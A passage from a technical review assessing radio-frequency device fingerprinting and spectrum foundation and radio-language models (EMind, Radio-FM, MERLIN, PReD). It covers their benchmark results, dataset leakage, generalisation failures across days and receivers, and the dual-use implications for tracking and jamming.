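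The Wi-Fi devices did not all contain the same radio chip, and different chips are easier to tell apart than two copies of the same chip. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from recognising the chip model rather than the individual device.

Al-Shawabka and colleagues attribute the better aircraft results to simpler signals and less interference. Another possible reason is that each ADS-B message contains the aircraft's own address, which a network may use instead of differences in the hardware. Cekic and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the preamble, the standard opening of each message, and still identified 82 per cent of transmissions from 100 aircraft. Networks therefore seem able to recognise aircraft by their hardware, but the differences between the two studies make it hard to say how much the address might add.

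Noise also affected accuracy. When the networks were trained on aircraft signals with an SNR above 5 dB and tested on signals below 2 dB, the better one was right 16 per cent of the time. With noisy training data and clean test data, accuracy was 89 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask about the SNR of both the training and test recordings.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because DARPA's contract prevents the researchers from releasing the recordings.

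### A different day, a different receiver

In a harder test, the same team recorded 20 software-defined radios with identical radio circuitry, all sending the same Wi-Fi message. They trained networks on recordings from one day and tested them on recordings from that day or a different one. They also made the same comparison on part of DARPA's Wi-Fi data. The table shows accuracy for single slices.

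| Recordings | Same day | Another day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 radios, each with its own antenna | close to 100% | 5% |
| 20 radios sharing one antenna | 83.5% | 8.7% |
| 20 radios connected by cable | 87.4% | 29.7% |
| DARPA Wi-Fi devices, without equalization | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| DARPA Wi-Fi devices, with equalization | 30.8% | 17.5% |

When each of 20 radios had its own antenna, a classifier's accuracy fell overnight from nearly perfect to no better than random guessing. The classifier had learned the path from each antenna to the receiver, which differed between radios and changed overnight. Sharing one antenna gave the radios similar paths but did not prevent the drop in accuracy. Accuracy still fell by two thirds when the radios were connected by cable, which keeps the path almost constant, so drift in the radios themselves may explain part of the loss.

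If anything, the DARPA comparison understates how much harder it is to identify devices on another day. The other-day test should have been easier because it had only 50 devices, while the same-day test had 100.

These recordings came from a single receiver, so they could not show what happens when the receiver changes. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2021) built *WiSig*, a public dataset, to separate the effects of transmitter, channel and receiver. They recorded ten million packets, or short bursts of data, from 174 ordinary Wi-Fi transmitters, using 41 receivers on four days in March 2021. The three earlier public datasets in their comparison had at most 25 transmitters each.

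A receiver's own manufacturing flaws affect every signal it records. Hanna and colleagues trained a network to tell ten transmitters apart using a single receiver. Its accuracy was 99 per cent on that receiver and below 33 per cent on others. Training with more receivers improved the network's performance on new ones, but the improvement levelled off at about 20 receivers.

Testing on a different day from training also lowered accuracy, although equalization reduced the loss. Same-day accuracy was above 99 per cent for six transmitters, but that test was very easy because the training and test signals came from the same half-second recording. The researchers found that the channel had clearly changed a week later, even though nobody had moved the transmitter or receiver. They suggest that people had moved things in the room.

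WiSig also confirms that transmitters are harder to identify in larger populations. With a small network and few signals per device, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent for ten transmitters to 53 per cent for 150. Better networks have since raised the second figure considerably, with Zhou and colleagues reporting about 92 per cent on the same 150 after training their foundation model on all the available examples. This is an improvement in telling known devices apart, but it does not establish that the model would work on a new receiver. Conditions in WiSig are also fairly easy, with signals above 10 dB and mostly a clear line of sight.

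### What a network may learn in place of the hardware

Cekic and colleagues give a simple account of these failures. Let $x_{\text{ideal}}$ be the signal as the transmitter's hardware shaped it. The receiver records

$$x = f_\theta(x_{\text{ideal}}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the channel, the frequency error or some other influence. Suppose $\theta$ stays fixed for each device during training but differs between devices. Then $\theta$ identifies the device just as well as the hardware does, and it is usually much easier to detect. A network trained to name the device will use it. When $\theta$ changes, the network has little else to go on.

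In one test, researchers took clean recordings of 19 Wi-Fi devices and used software to add a different channel to each device on each simulated day. The network's accuracy was 98 per cent on the day it was trained on and 5.8 per cent on another day, close to the 5.3 per cent expected from guessing. Simulated changes in carrier frequency had a similar effect, with accuracy of 9.7 per cent on a new day. Madhow (2020), in *Learning RF signatures with complex CNNs*, calls this reliance on channel and carrier frequency cheating, but the training process rewards it.

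This failure can be partly corrected. Cekic and colleagues varied the channel artificially during training and testing, so that it no longer identified a particular device. Accuracy on a new day rose to 48 per cent after training on one simulated day, 80 per cent after three and 98 per cent after ten. Correcting the frequency error worked better than varying it, and raised accuracy to 96 per cent. Equalization did badly because the remaining errors were large enough to hide the hardware differences. Al-Shawabka and colleagues found that equalization helped on DARPA's data, so its value probably depends on the devices and the method.

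Simulated days are easier to handle than real ones because the researchers had a mathematical model of how each day differed. But retraining on more varied recordings may fix a model that fails on a new day, as with modulation classifiers.

An identifier inside the message causes a different problem. Wi-Fi devices normally include an address in their packets, and a neural network that receives the whole packet can learn to identify the device by reading it. Accuracy may then be high on every day and with every receiver, so a test under distribution shift will not expose the mistake. In *MAC ID Spoofing-Resistant Radio Fingerprinting*, Jian, Rendon and colleagues aimed for fingerprints that do not depend on this address. Hanna and colleagues gave all their transmitters the same address and had them send random data. Zhou and colleagues removed the aircraft address from their ADS-B test set.

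A model that identifies transmitters by reading their addresses is useless for security, because it would accept any impostor that had copied an address. It would also add nothing for an observer, who could read an unencrypted address with ordinary software. An assessor who finds high accuracy should therefore test the model on two devices that have swapped addresses before concluding that it recognises hardware.

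### Known and unknown transmitters

All the accuracy figures so far come from closed-set tests, in which every transmitter is one the classifier was trained to recognize. A receiver in a city picks up signals mostly from unknown devices, and a closed-set classifier would misidentify every one of them as a known device.

An open-set system can decline to choose. *A Federated Learning-based Lightweight Network with Zero Trust for UAV Authentication* (2025), which deals with drones, writes the possible answers as

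$$\mathcal{Y} = \{y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K, y_U\},$$

where $y_1$ to $y_K$ are the known classes and $y_U$ means "unknown". A simple way to build such a system is to reject any signal whose best match scores below a threshold, with the same kind of trade-off between errors as in energy detection.

The false acceptance rate matters most when unknown transmitters are common. A system that wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of unknown transmitters will produce about 100 false matches if it receives signals from 10,000 of them while searching for one particular device. This can happen even if its closed-set accuracy is perfect, because closed-set accuracy is measured only on known transmitters.

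A fair open-set test needs many transmitters, as Hanna and colleagues point out, because some must be kept out of training. Some of these unseen transmitters should be the same model as the known devices, since an unfamiliar brand is much easier to reject than another unit of a known phone model.

Researchers are working on the open-set problem. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Open-world Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification via Augmented Semi-supervised Learning*, report that their model recognised both known and unknown classes on three datasets and beat several earlier methods by a wide margin. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a system that separates unknown drone signals from known ones, groups similar unknown signals, and learns each group as a new class. The difficulty is that a model can lose old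 classes as it learns new ones, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. If such systems become reliable, users will no longer need labelled recordings of a target in advance. That would help both an airport facing a new kind of drone and someone watching for a device they have never recorded.

SkyLLM (2026) applies a language model to the same problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, whose paper shares a co-author with the SkyLLM paper, the system derives features from the amplitude, phase and timing of I/Q samples of drone signals. It converts these features into the form a language model uses for words and passes them to a language model whose own parameters stay fixed. The system then identifies the drone or rejects the signal as unknown. Their short description includes no accuracy figures. An assessor would want to know the false acceptance rate and whether SkyLLM identifies types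 of drone or individual drones.

The federated learning and incremental learning papers identify types of drone rather than individual drones. An airport may need to know only the type, but following one particular drone requires individual identification. In *UAV Individual Identification via Distilled RF Fingerprints-Based LLM in ISAC Networks*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, an old and fairly small language model, to drone signals and transferred what it had learned to a network with only 0.15 million parameters. The small network identified 20 commercial drones with 98.4 per cent accuracy and took less than three milliseconds for each answer. This shows that individual identification can run on very modest hardware, but the result covers only 20 drones on one radio channel and does not show how often the network would mistake another drone for one of them.

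### Catching impersonated devices

The clearest defensive use is still the one from the 1990s, in which a network checks a device's identity by comparing its signal with the fingerprint on record. Al-Shawabka and colleagues see the method as suited to small sensors and medical implants, which may lack the power for cryptography. The receiver does all the checking, so the device needs no extra hardware or energy. An air traffic system could in principle use the same method to check whether a message came from the aircraft it identifies as the sender.

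Verifying a device's claimed identity is easier than working out which device sent a signal, because the receiver compares the signal with one fingerprint instead of thousands. The steep loss of accuracy at 5,000 devices therefore matters less. The defender also owns or registers the devices, chooses the receivers and can record new examples whenever conditions change. The frequency error is unstable, but Cekic and colleagues note that a receiver could follow its slow drift from packet to packet and treat a sudden jump as a sign of an impostor.

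Someone trying to follow a stranger's phone has few of these advantages, so poor results on new days and receivers hinder covert tracking more than they hinder access control, at least until models become more robust.

However, a defender has to deal with deliberate deception, which ordinary accuracy tests don't include. Cekic and colleagues describe fingerprints as a supplement to conventional security. That seems right even for a very accurate model, because an occasional error could cut off a legitimate device or let in an attacker.

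### Are fingerprints hard to imitate or escape?

Published experiments show that some radio fingerprints can be imitated, contrary to Al-Shawabka and colleagues' claim that other devices cannot imitate them. Cekic and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers fooled systems based on clock errors and impersonated devices whose fingerprints consisted of modulation errors. Those systems used a few features chosen by hand. A neural network can draw on many more, which might make it harder to deceive, but Cao, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*, found that impersonation was possible against learned fingerprints as well.

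Copying a transmitter's fingerprint is harder than copying its address, so a fingerprint check can still stop a careless or poorly equipped impostor. Phone companies disconnected a large number of cloned phones using imperfect checks. Anyone relying on a fingerprint to protect something valuable should ask for test results against an attacker who knows the system exists, and should keep using cryptography.

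A person who wants to avoid identification does not need to resemble any particular device. Many phones change their Wi-Fi address to make tracking harder, but this does not change the hardware. *Real-time Device Fingerprinting and Re-identification in GNUradio* reports 94 per cent accuracy in re-identifying Wi-Fi devices that were using false addresses. That was an indoor closed-set test, which is much easier than finding one phone in a crowd, but it shows that changing the address does not guarantee anonymity.

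A transmitter's fingerprint can also change. DARPA's programme included a task in which a transmitter would learn to make its own fingerprint more distinctive, which assumes that software can alter it. Privacy researchers have instead worked on hiding fingerprints while keeping the connection usable. Temperature and ageing also change fingerprints, but it is uncertain how quickly they make a transmitter unrecognisable, because most of the evidence covers short periods. WiSig's recordings were made on four days over about three weeks, so they cannot show whether a model would still recognise a phone after a year.

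## What general pretraining adds

Narrow classifiers need labelled recordings for every new task, and usually more of them when the place or the receiver changes. Developers of radio foundation models hope to reduce the labelling by first training a network on a large collection of unlabelled recordings. The fairest way to measure the benefit is to compare the pretrained network with the same network trained from scratch on the same labels, or with a good narrow model. Many papers instead compare one foundation model with another, which does not show how much pretraining contributed to either.

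### Filling in missing pieces

One way to train without labels is masked reconstruction, in which the network fills in missing pieces of a recording. Luo, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *EMind*, used this method for a model with 110 million parameters:

1. They cut each recording into short patches of eight I/Q samples.
2. They hid three quarters of the patches at random.
3. An encoder turned the remaining quarter into features.
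4. A second network, the decoder, used those features to predict the hidden patches.
5. Training adjusted both networks to make the predictions closer to the real patches.

The usual measure of error, or loss, is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{y}_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $y_i$ is what patch $i$ contained and $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction. Visible patches don't count, because the network could copy them. After pretraining, developers usually discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

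The network cannot predict random noise from the noise around it, so it can reduce its error only by learning a signal's regularities, such as how often it changes and which amplitudes and phases it uses. A modulation classifier needs much the same information. The task also has to be moderately hard. If too little is missing, the network can simply copy neighbouring samples, but it can't fill the gaps when too much of the signal is hidden. Zhou and colleagues, who used the same method for their model Radio-FM, got the best results by hiding 60 per cent of each recording, and accuracy fell sharply at 90 per cent.

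EMind's pretraining data consisted of 81 million recordings from 14 datasets covering communications, radar, interference and device identification. About 93 per cent of the recordings, however, came from collections made for identifying devices. Luo and colleagues used only recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6 dB for pretraining. The training took less than 24 hours, which puts it far below the computing thresholds in AI laws.

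SpectrumFM is pretrained on two tasks, masked reconstruction and predicting the next stretch of signal. Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues report that the combination worked better than either task alone.

### Matching altered copies

Contrastive learning does not ask the network to rebuild anything. Mashaal and Abou-Zeid (2025), in *IQFM*, describe a version with three steps:

1. Make two altered copies of a recording, for example by shifting it in time or blanking out part of it.
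2. Pass both copies through the same encoder.
3. Adjust the encoder so that the two copies produce similar features, while copies of different recordings produce dissimilar ones.

The encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, so the choice of alterations largely determines which tasks it is good for. IQFM's recordings came from four antennas, and small phase differences between antennas reveal a signal's direction. When the researchers randomly silenced some of the antennas, the encoder recognised modulation with 99.8 per cent accuracy from ten labelled examples per class, but its accuracy at finding direction was only 8 per cent. When they instead blanked out the same moments on all four antennas, accuracy rose to 92 per cent for direction and fell to 16 per cent for modulation. A mixture of alterations gave 96 per cent for modulation and 89 per cent for direction.

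IQFM has only about 341,000 parameters. Its 1.1 million recordings all came from one testbed, and these results are for signals from that same testbed.

### Predicting features

Mohamed, Aboulfotouh and Abou-Zeid (2026), in *LatentWave*, object that masked reconstruction makes a network spend capacity on noise and fine variations in amplitude that few tasks require. Their alternative, latent prediction, also hides part of the input, but the network predicts the features of the hidden part instead of its exact content:

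1. A context encoder processes the visible parts of a spectrogram.
2. A target encoder processes the whole spectrogram and produces the features to predict.
3. A small predictor uses the context encoder's output to estimate the target features of the hidden parts.
4. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The target encoder is a running average of earlier versions of the context encoder, so it changes slowly. Without this averaging, both encoders could reach a perfect score by producing the same features for every input.

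Mohamed and colleagues pretrained a masked-reconstruction model on the same 25,000 or so spectrograms and channel measurements as the latent-prediction model. With both encoders frozen, latent prediction reached 80.9 per cent in recognising types of signal and masked reconstruction reached 80.3 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. A network trained on the task with labels reached 86.5 per cent.

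The choice of what to hide mattered much more. Hiding whole frequency bands instead of rectangular regions lowered LatentWave's accuracy on signal types to 66.1 per cent, but it also reduced the average error in locating a 5G device from 2.54 to 2.32 metres. The labelled network's error was 0.71 metres, so the frozen features were a poor substitute for training on that task.

*WirelessJEPA* (Chu, Mashaal and Abou-Zeid, 2026) applied latent prediction to I/Q samples, using the same encoder design and pretraining data as IQFM. With 500 labelled examples per class, the new model beat IQFM on four of five outside datasets. It identified four transmitters with 90.5 per cent accuracy, against 83.4 per cent for IQFM, but was slightly worse at recognising types of satellite-navigation jamming. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Chu and colleagues chose the masking pattern that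 had done best on most of these tasks.

Their results on RadioML 2016.10a are hard to reconcile with other work. They report 74.8 per cent for WirelessJEPA and 65.9 per cent for IQFM, whereas Mashaal and Abou-Zeid measured at most 50 per cent for IQFM with 500 examples per class. WirelessJEPA's score is also well above the roughly 64 per cent that much larger models reach with all the training data. The papers may have counted examples differently or tested at different noise levels. The gap between the two models may be real, but neither score is comparable with those in other papers.

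General pretraining still favours some tasks over others. The method's name is a poor guide to which ones, so the only reliable way to find out is to test the finished model on the task in question.

### Radio-FM and its rivals

Zhou and colleagues ran the broadest test of pretraining on I/Q samples. Their Radio-FM, from August 2026, comes in five sizes, from 2.4 to 115 million parameters. They pretrained every size on the same 15 datasets, which contain about 20 million recordings, nearly half of them from WiSig, the public collection of Wi-Fi transmissions. They then fine-tuned the models on 15 test sets covering modulations, radar waveforms, individual transmitters, wireless technologies and interference. For comparison, they fine-tuned EMind and SpectrumFM on the same sets.

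At least one version of Radio-FM beat both SpectrumFM and EMind on 13 of the 15 datasets, but its lead varied widely. No version led on RadioML 2016.10a, where SpectrumFM scored half a point higher than the largest Radio-FM. On DeepRadar2022, which has 23 kinds of radar waveform, Radio-FM reached 87.5 per cent, compared with 79.8 for EMind and 69.6 for SpectrumFM.

Part of the explanation is SpectrumFM's input limit. The model accepts only 128 I/Q samples at a time and discards the rest of a longer recording. It loses nothing on RadioML 2016.10a, where every recording is 128 samples long, but DeepRadar2022 recordings have 1,024 samples, so it discards seven-eighths of each one. The limit does not explain Radio-FM's lead over EMind, which also accepts long recordings.

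### When test data also supplied the pretraining

Another likely reason for the lead over EMind is that DeepRadar2022 was one of Radio-FM's 15 pretraining datasets. On RadChar, a second radar test that was not among them, Radio-FM led EMind by only 0.4 percentage points, 90.1 to 89.7 per cent.

Eight of the 15 test sets have the same names as pretraining sets, and a ninth is a selection from WiSig. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test recordings out of pretraining. Their rivals had a smaller overlap. According to the papers that introduced those models, EMind's pretraining included two of the nine datasets and SpectrumFM's included two others. Sorting the published results by this overlap gives a clear pattern:

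| Test sets | Number of sets | Average lead of the largest Radio-FM over the better rival |
|---|---|---|
| In Radio-FM's pretraining data only | 5 | 5.9 points |
| In the pretraining data of Radio-FM and one rival | 4 | 1.5 points |
| Not in Radio-FM's pretraining data | 6 | 0.1 points |

The sample is small, and the pattern could have other causes. Two of the six datasets in the last row leave little room for improvement, because noise limits scores on one and EMind already exceeds 99 per cent on the other. Still, on data that was new to it, Radio-FM was on average no better than the best earlier model.

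Pretraining used no labels, so even if it included test recordings, the model did not learn the answers. It could still have adapted to a particular simulator, receiver or set of transmitters. This need not be a flaw in practice, because a spectrum authority, or anyone else able to record in the relevant bands, could pretrain a model on their own unlabelled recordings and then use it in those bands. The results are good evidence for that kind of use, but much weaker evidence that a downloaded model would work on signals unlike its pretraining data.

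Developers of wireless foundation models often use the same datasets for pretraining and evaluation. A survey by Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues lists 66 datasets used for these models, and developers used 30 of them for both purposes. Only 22 were explicitly public, which makes it hard for outsiders to check for data leaks between the two stages.

### How few is "few-shot"?

Developers often claim that a pretrained model can learn a new task from a handful of examples. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 10-, 50- and 100-shot fine-tuning. On datasets sorted by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), "10-shot" means ten examples at each SNR level. RadioML 2016.10a has 20 SNR levels and 11 modulations. If there are ten examples for each modulation at each level, as in EMind's tests, 10-shot training would use 200 examples per modulation and 2,200 in total. 100-shot training would use 22,000, a tenth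 of the dataset.

That is about as many labels as Yin and colleagues used to train their small combined classifier, which scored 55.8 per cent. In the 100-shot test on the same dataset, EMind scored 51.0 per cent, the largest Radio-FM 56.5 per cent and SpectrumFM 61.2 per cent. Assuming the label counts match, only SpectrumFM clearly outperformed the small, narrow classifier.

The transmitter datasets have no SNR labels, so "10-shot" there literally means ten recordings of each device. The results for the largest Radio-FM model and for EMind were as follows.

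| Labelled recordings per transmitter | Radio-FM, 100 aircraft | EMind, 100 aircraft | Radio-FM, 150 Wi-Fi devices | EMind, 150 Wi-Fi devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.1% | 35.4% | 11.8% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 39.0% | 17.4% |
| 100 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 52.0% | 32.4% |
| All training examples | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.6% | 91.5% |

The two models perform almost equally when trained on all the examples, so a comparison at that point would hide large differences in how quickly they learn. Neither can reliably identify a transmitter after training on ten examples, although 11.8 per cent accuracy on the Wi-Fi devices is still about 18 times better than guessing.

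EMind may have led with ten recordings per aircraft because its pretraining data included signals from more than 140 civil aircraft, while Radio-FM's datasets contained none. Familiarity with the signals can't be the whole explanation, though, because EMind did worse than Radio-FM on the Wi-Fi devices even though its pretraining also included 18 million WiSig recordings.

The experiment did not include a network trained from scratch on the same few examples, so it does not show how much of this accuracy is due to pretraining. In the nearest comparison, with 100 recordings per Wi-Fi device, Radio-FM only roughly matched the 53 per cent accuracy that Hanna and colleagues' small network reached without pretraining, though the two tests may have differed in the number of signals.

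### Pretraining helps small models most

Zhou and colleagues did train Radio-FM from scratch on the full training sets. The table gives average accuracy over all 15 test sets.

| Parameters | Trained from scratch | Pretrained and fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | 61.8% | 72.3% | 10.5 points |
| 6.8 million | 67.0% | 76.0% | 9.1 points |
| 17.4 million | 71.7% | 77.5% | 5.9 points |
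| 51.7 million | 74.0% | 77.7% | 3.7 points |
| 114.6 million | 74.6% | 77.8% | 3.2 points |

These averages are approximate because some of the scores behind them look wrong. For example, several of the second-largest model's scores for training from scratch are identical to its scores for fine-tuning with 100 examples. The trend is still plausible. Pretraining raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 10.5 points and the largest model's by 3.2.

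On these figures, a pretrained model with 6.8 million parameters was more accurate than one 17 times larger that had no pretraining. Among pretrained models, going from 17 to 115 million parameters added only 0.3 points. Limiting model size would therefore do little to restrict these abilities, since a model small enough for an ordinary laptop has nearly all of them.

Model size made more difference when labels were scarce. With ten examples for each Wi-Fi transmitter, accuracy rose from 5.5 per cent for the middle-sized model to 11.8 per cent for the largest. For the aircraft, the two models differed by less than three percentage points.

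### Labels

The best-supported benefit of pretraining is that users need fewer labels. Mashaal and Abou-Zeid compared IQFM with the same network trained from scratch, using equal numbers of labelled examples. In one test, the networks had to identify four cellular base stations absent from IQFM's pretraining data. With one example per station, IQFM reached 66.9 per cent and the network trained from scratch reached 26.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. With 500 examples per station, the benefit disappeared, and the scores were 96.0 and 96.6 per cent respectively. On RadioML 2016.10a, IQFM's lead with 500 examples per class was less than one percentage point.

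EMind's advantage also shrinks with more labeled examples, but less sharply. On RadChar's five radar waveforms, it beat a conventional image-style network by 6.4 points in the 10-shot test and 2.2 points in the 100-shot test.

Pretraining can still help when more labelled recordings are available. Luo and colleagues also tested EMind on 112 ship transmitters, training it on half of the recordings. It scored 57.1 per cent, 15 percentage points more than the better of two networks trained from scratch. On 198 aircraft, with a tenth of the recordings used for training, it scored 99.9 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the better of the two networks. Ships and aircraft both broadcast an identifying number, so these leads would be more convincing if the test recordings didn't contain those numbers.

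General pretraining may also help models handle weak signals, where narrow models are least dependable. At −10 dB, EMind recognised 86.7 per cent of RadChar's waveforms, compared with 79.2 per cent for the best narrow model, while at 0 dB both were almost perfect. *SpectrumFM* reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 for detecting signals at −4 dB.

Needing fewer labels might let a defender recognise a new source of interference on the day it appears. It would also help someone who wants to recognise a particular group of radios but has only a few recordings of them. The benefit is smaller for common signals, which already have large labelled datasets.

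### Separate models and time

A shared encoder could in principle replace many narrow models. Aboulfotouh and Abou-Zeid (2025), in *Multimodal Wireless Foundation Models*, built one that accepts both I/Q samples and image-like inputs such as spectrograms. They pretrained it on only 3,200 examples of each kind and adapted it to five tasks, including transmitter identification, interference recognition and locating a 5G device. They report that the model, whose weights are public, beat an earlier I/Q model on the I/Q tasks and was competitive on the others.

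The saving requires the encoder to stay the same for every task. Full fine-tuning changes all the encoder's parameters, so the user ends up with a separate model for each task. Most of Radio-FM's best results came from full fine-tuning. With 100-shot training sets, the middle-sized version averaged about 65 per cent when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of it, and 44 per cent when they froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its features.

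The loss is sometimes smaller. Luo and colleagues found that a simple classifier on EMind's frozen features came close to full fine-tuning on four modulation datasets. A compromise is to freeze the encoder and add a small number of adjustable parameters for each task. IQFM needed about 84,000 of these, a quarter of its original size, to match full training on the four base stations.

Pretraining can also save the user time, because a pretrained network starts fine-tuning with useful features. EMind learned most of these features early, and Luo and colleagues used a version saved after fewer than four of the ten planned passes through the data. But much of the work moves to the developer. Zhou and colleagues had to clean and standardise their datasets extensively to combine them, because research groups store and simulate signals in different ways. When a developer publishes the weights, everyone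 else can skip that work, including people who could not have done it themselves.

### Untested in the field

The survey by Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues includes 12 models for signal recognition or demodulation. Three of them (IQFM, WirelessJEPA and a demodulation model) were tested on data clearly different from their pretraining data. Five were tested on data from a related source, three only on data from the same source, and one did not fit any group. The strongest evidence for transfer in signal recognition therefore comes from two models that one laboratory pretrained on the same recordings. Abou-Zeid, who leads that work, is also a co-author of the survey.

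IQFM's results were uneven across tasks. Its frozen features could distinguish base stations, but with 500 examples per class they gave only 42.7 per cent accuracy in choosing among five antenna beams. A network trained from scratch reached 89.5 per cent, and IQFM overtook it only after the researchers added adjustable parameters.

The survey finds it hard to attribute such successes and failures to any one cause, because models differ in their data, input, architecture, pretraining task and adaptation method at once. The survey also warns against treating recognition and demodulation as equivalent, so success at recognition is weak evidence that a model could help read a message.

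Radio-FM appeared after the survey's cut-off in June 2026. Its best evidence of transfer is probably the aircraft test, since its pretraining data contained no aircraft signals and the researchers had removed the aircraft's addresses. But where a dataset had no official split, Radio-FM randomly assigned 80 per cent of the recordings to training and 20 per cent to testing. A random split can put recordings made minutes apart by the same receiver in both the training and test sets. Earlier fingerprinting networks scored nearly 100 per cent with such splits but failed on signals recorded the next day.

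The 15 tests are also closed-set, and the published scores are averages over all noise levels. These results do not show how Radio-FM would respond to a transmitter it had never encountered, how often it would raise a false alarm in a crowded band, or how accurate it would be after a change of receiver. Pretraining on varied recordings could plausibly help with each. To find out, researchers would have to record new signals on other days and with other receivers, and compare the pretrained model with the same network trained from scratch.

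## Models that connect radio signals to language

An encoder such as EMind turns a recording into features, but the user needs a separate head for every task. Some researchers have instead connected an encoder to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, so a user can type a question about a recording and get a written answer. Two such combined models, MERLIN and PReD, appeared in March 2026. Both recommend ways to counter jamming, and MERLIN also recommends ways to jam.

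### Joining an encoder to a language model

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Anything that can be turned into lists of the same length can go into the model alongside the text. Shen, She and colleagues (2026), in *MERLIN*, made the connection in four steps:

1. A signal encoder, in this case EMind, turns the I/Q samples into a sequence of features.
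2. A small network called a projector converts the features into lists as long as a word's embedding.
3. The software puts these lists next to the embeddings of the user's question.
4. The language model generates an answer, one token at a time.

Training uses recordings paired with questions and reference answers. For a recording $x$, a question $q$ and a reference answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_M$, it minimises

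$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p\big(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1},\, q,\, g(f_\theta(x))\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the encoder and $g$ the projector. The loss is small when the model gives each token of the reference answer a high probability. The model therefore learns to reproduce the reference wording, whether the answer is one letter or a paragraph of advice.

Other developers turn the signal into a picture and use a model that already accepts images. Zou, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *RF-GPT*, using spectrograms of civilian wireless signals. They had a text-only language model write 625,000 training examples about some 120,000 synthetic radio scenes, so nobody had to label the scenes by hand. The simplest method is to put the I/Q samples into the prompt as numbers. This requires no new training, but ordinary text contains few such lists for a language model to learn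 from.

### Who built MERLIN and PReD

The National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university, contributed to both MERLIN and PReD, as did Tsinghua University and several other civilian institutions. Seven researchers worked on both models. MERLIN's developers also include an artificial intelligence institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. *PReD* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its model as covering perception, recognition and decision-making.

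| | MERLIN | PReD |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the signal | I/Q samples | Four pictures, including a spectrogram and a plot of the waveform |
| Language model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Parameters | about 4 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Radio training examples | 134,107 (EM-134K) | 1.33 million (PReD-1.3M) |
| Processors | 8 Nvidia A100s | 16 Nvidia A100s |
| Recommendations in the benchmark | Jamming and counter-jamming | Counter-jamming only |

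Both teams started from open-weight language models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The hardware they used would be expensive for a hobbyist, but many university departments and small companies could afford it.

Shen and colleagues trained MERLIN in two stages. They first trained the encoder, projector and language model together on EM-134K. They then made two copies of the trained model. They kept one fixed and gave it clean signals. They gave the other noisier versions of the same signals and trained it to answer correctly and to produce features similar to the first copy's. Accuracy on signals below 0 dB rose from 59.7 to 65.1 per cent.

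MERLIN's training data and benchmark are public. Its official code repository, *MERLIN* by eye1patch, includes code for running the model but not for training it. The repository lists the weights as a planned release, but they have evidently come out since, because Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LEMMO*, tested a released version in November.

### Scores on the two benchmarks

MERLIN's benchmark, EM-Bench, has 300 questions for each of 14 tasks. Ten tasks test perception, such as recognising a modulation, measuring a property of a radar signal or identifying a type of interference. Each perception question has five options: the right answer, three wrong ones and "unable to answer". Random guessing would score 20 per cent, or 25 per cent if "unable to answer" were never chosen. The other four tasks ask for written recommendations on how to jam communications or radar and how to protect each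 from jamming.

The table gives average accuracy on the perception tasks. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording of the recommendations matches the reference answers, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Perception | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 13.1% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.7% | 0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 23.2% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.9% | 0.10 |
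| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.4% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9% | 0.33 |
| MERLIN | 78.3% | 0.39 |

According to Shen and colleagues, all the models except MERLIN received the signals as text. GPT-5's average score was close to what guessing would produce, but its results varied by task. It counted radar pulses correctly 52.7 per cent of the time but answered none of the 300 questions on another radar property correctly. Guessing would almost certainly have produced some correct answers, so GPT-5 may have kept choosing "unable to answer".

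On PReD-Bench, general models received pictures instead of numbers and did little better. PReD recognised 72.0 per cent of modulations, while the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 29.0 per cent. PReD also picked the right transmitter in 69.4 per cent of questions. This was a closed-set test, with the candidates listed in the question, so it provides little evidence about following an unknown device.

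Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-5 correctly identified where a signal began and ended 61.0 per cent of the time when given options to choose from, but only 7.2 per cent of the time without them. PReD's accuracy fell from 99.3 to 80.6 per cent when the options were removed.

Both papers compare their models only with other language models, which is their main weakness for assessing uplift. PReD scores 72 per cent on modulation questions drawn from RadioML 2016.10a, a dataset on which the best classifiers score in the low to mid sixties. These scores are not directly comparable, because the classifiers must choose among all 11 modulations, while PReD chooses among four plus "unable to answer".

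Zhai, Chang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Instruction-Conditioned Electromagnetic Spectrum Understanding via Budget-Adaptive Signal Tokenization*. They built a signal encoder and used it with a simple classifier and with two language models. On the same collection of signals, the classifier recognised 49.4 per cent of modulations, while the language models recognised 40.9 and 44.1 per cent. An ordinary object detector also beat both language models at finding and labelling signals in a spectrogram.

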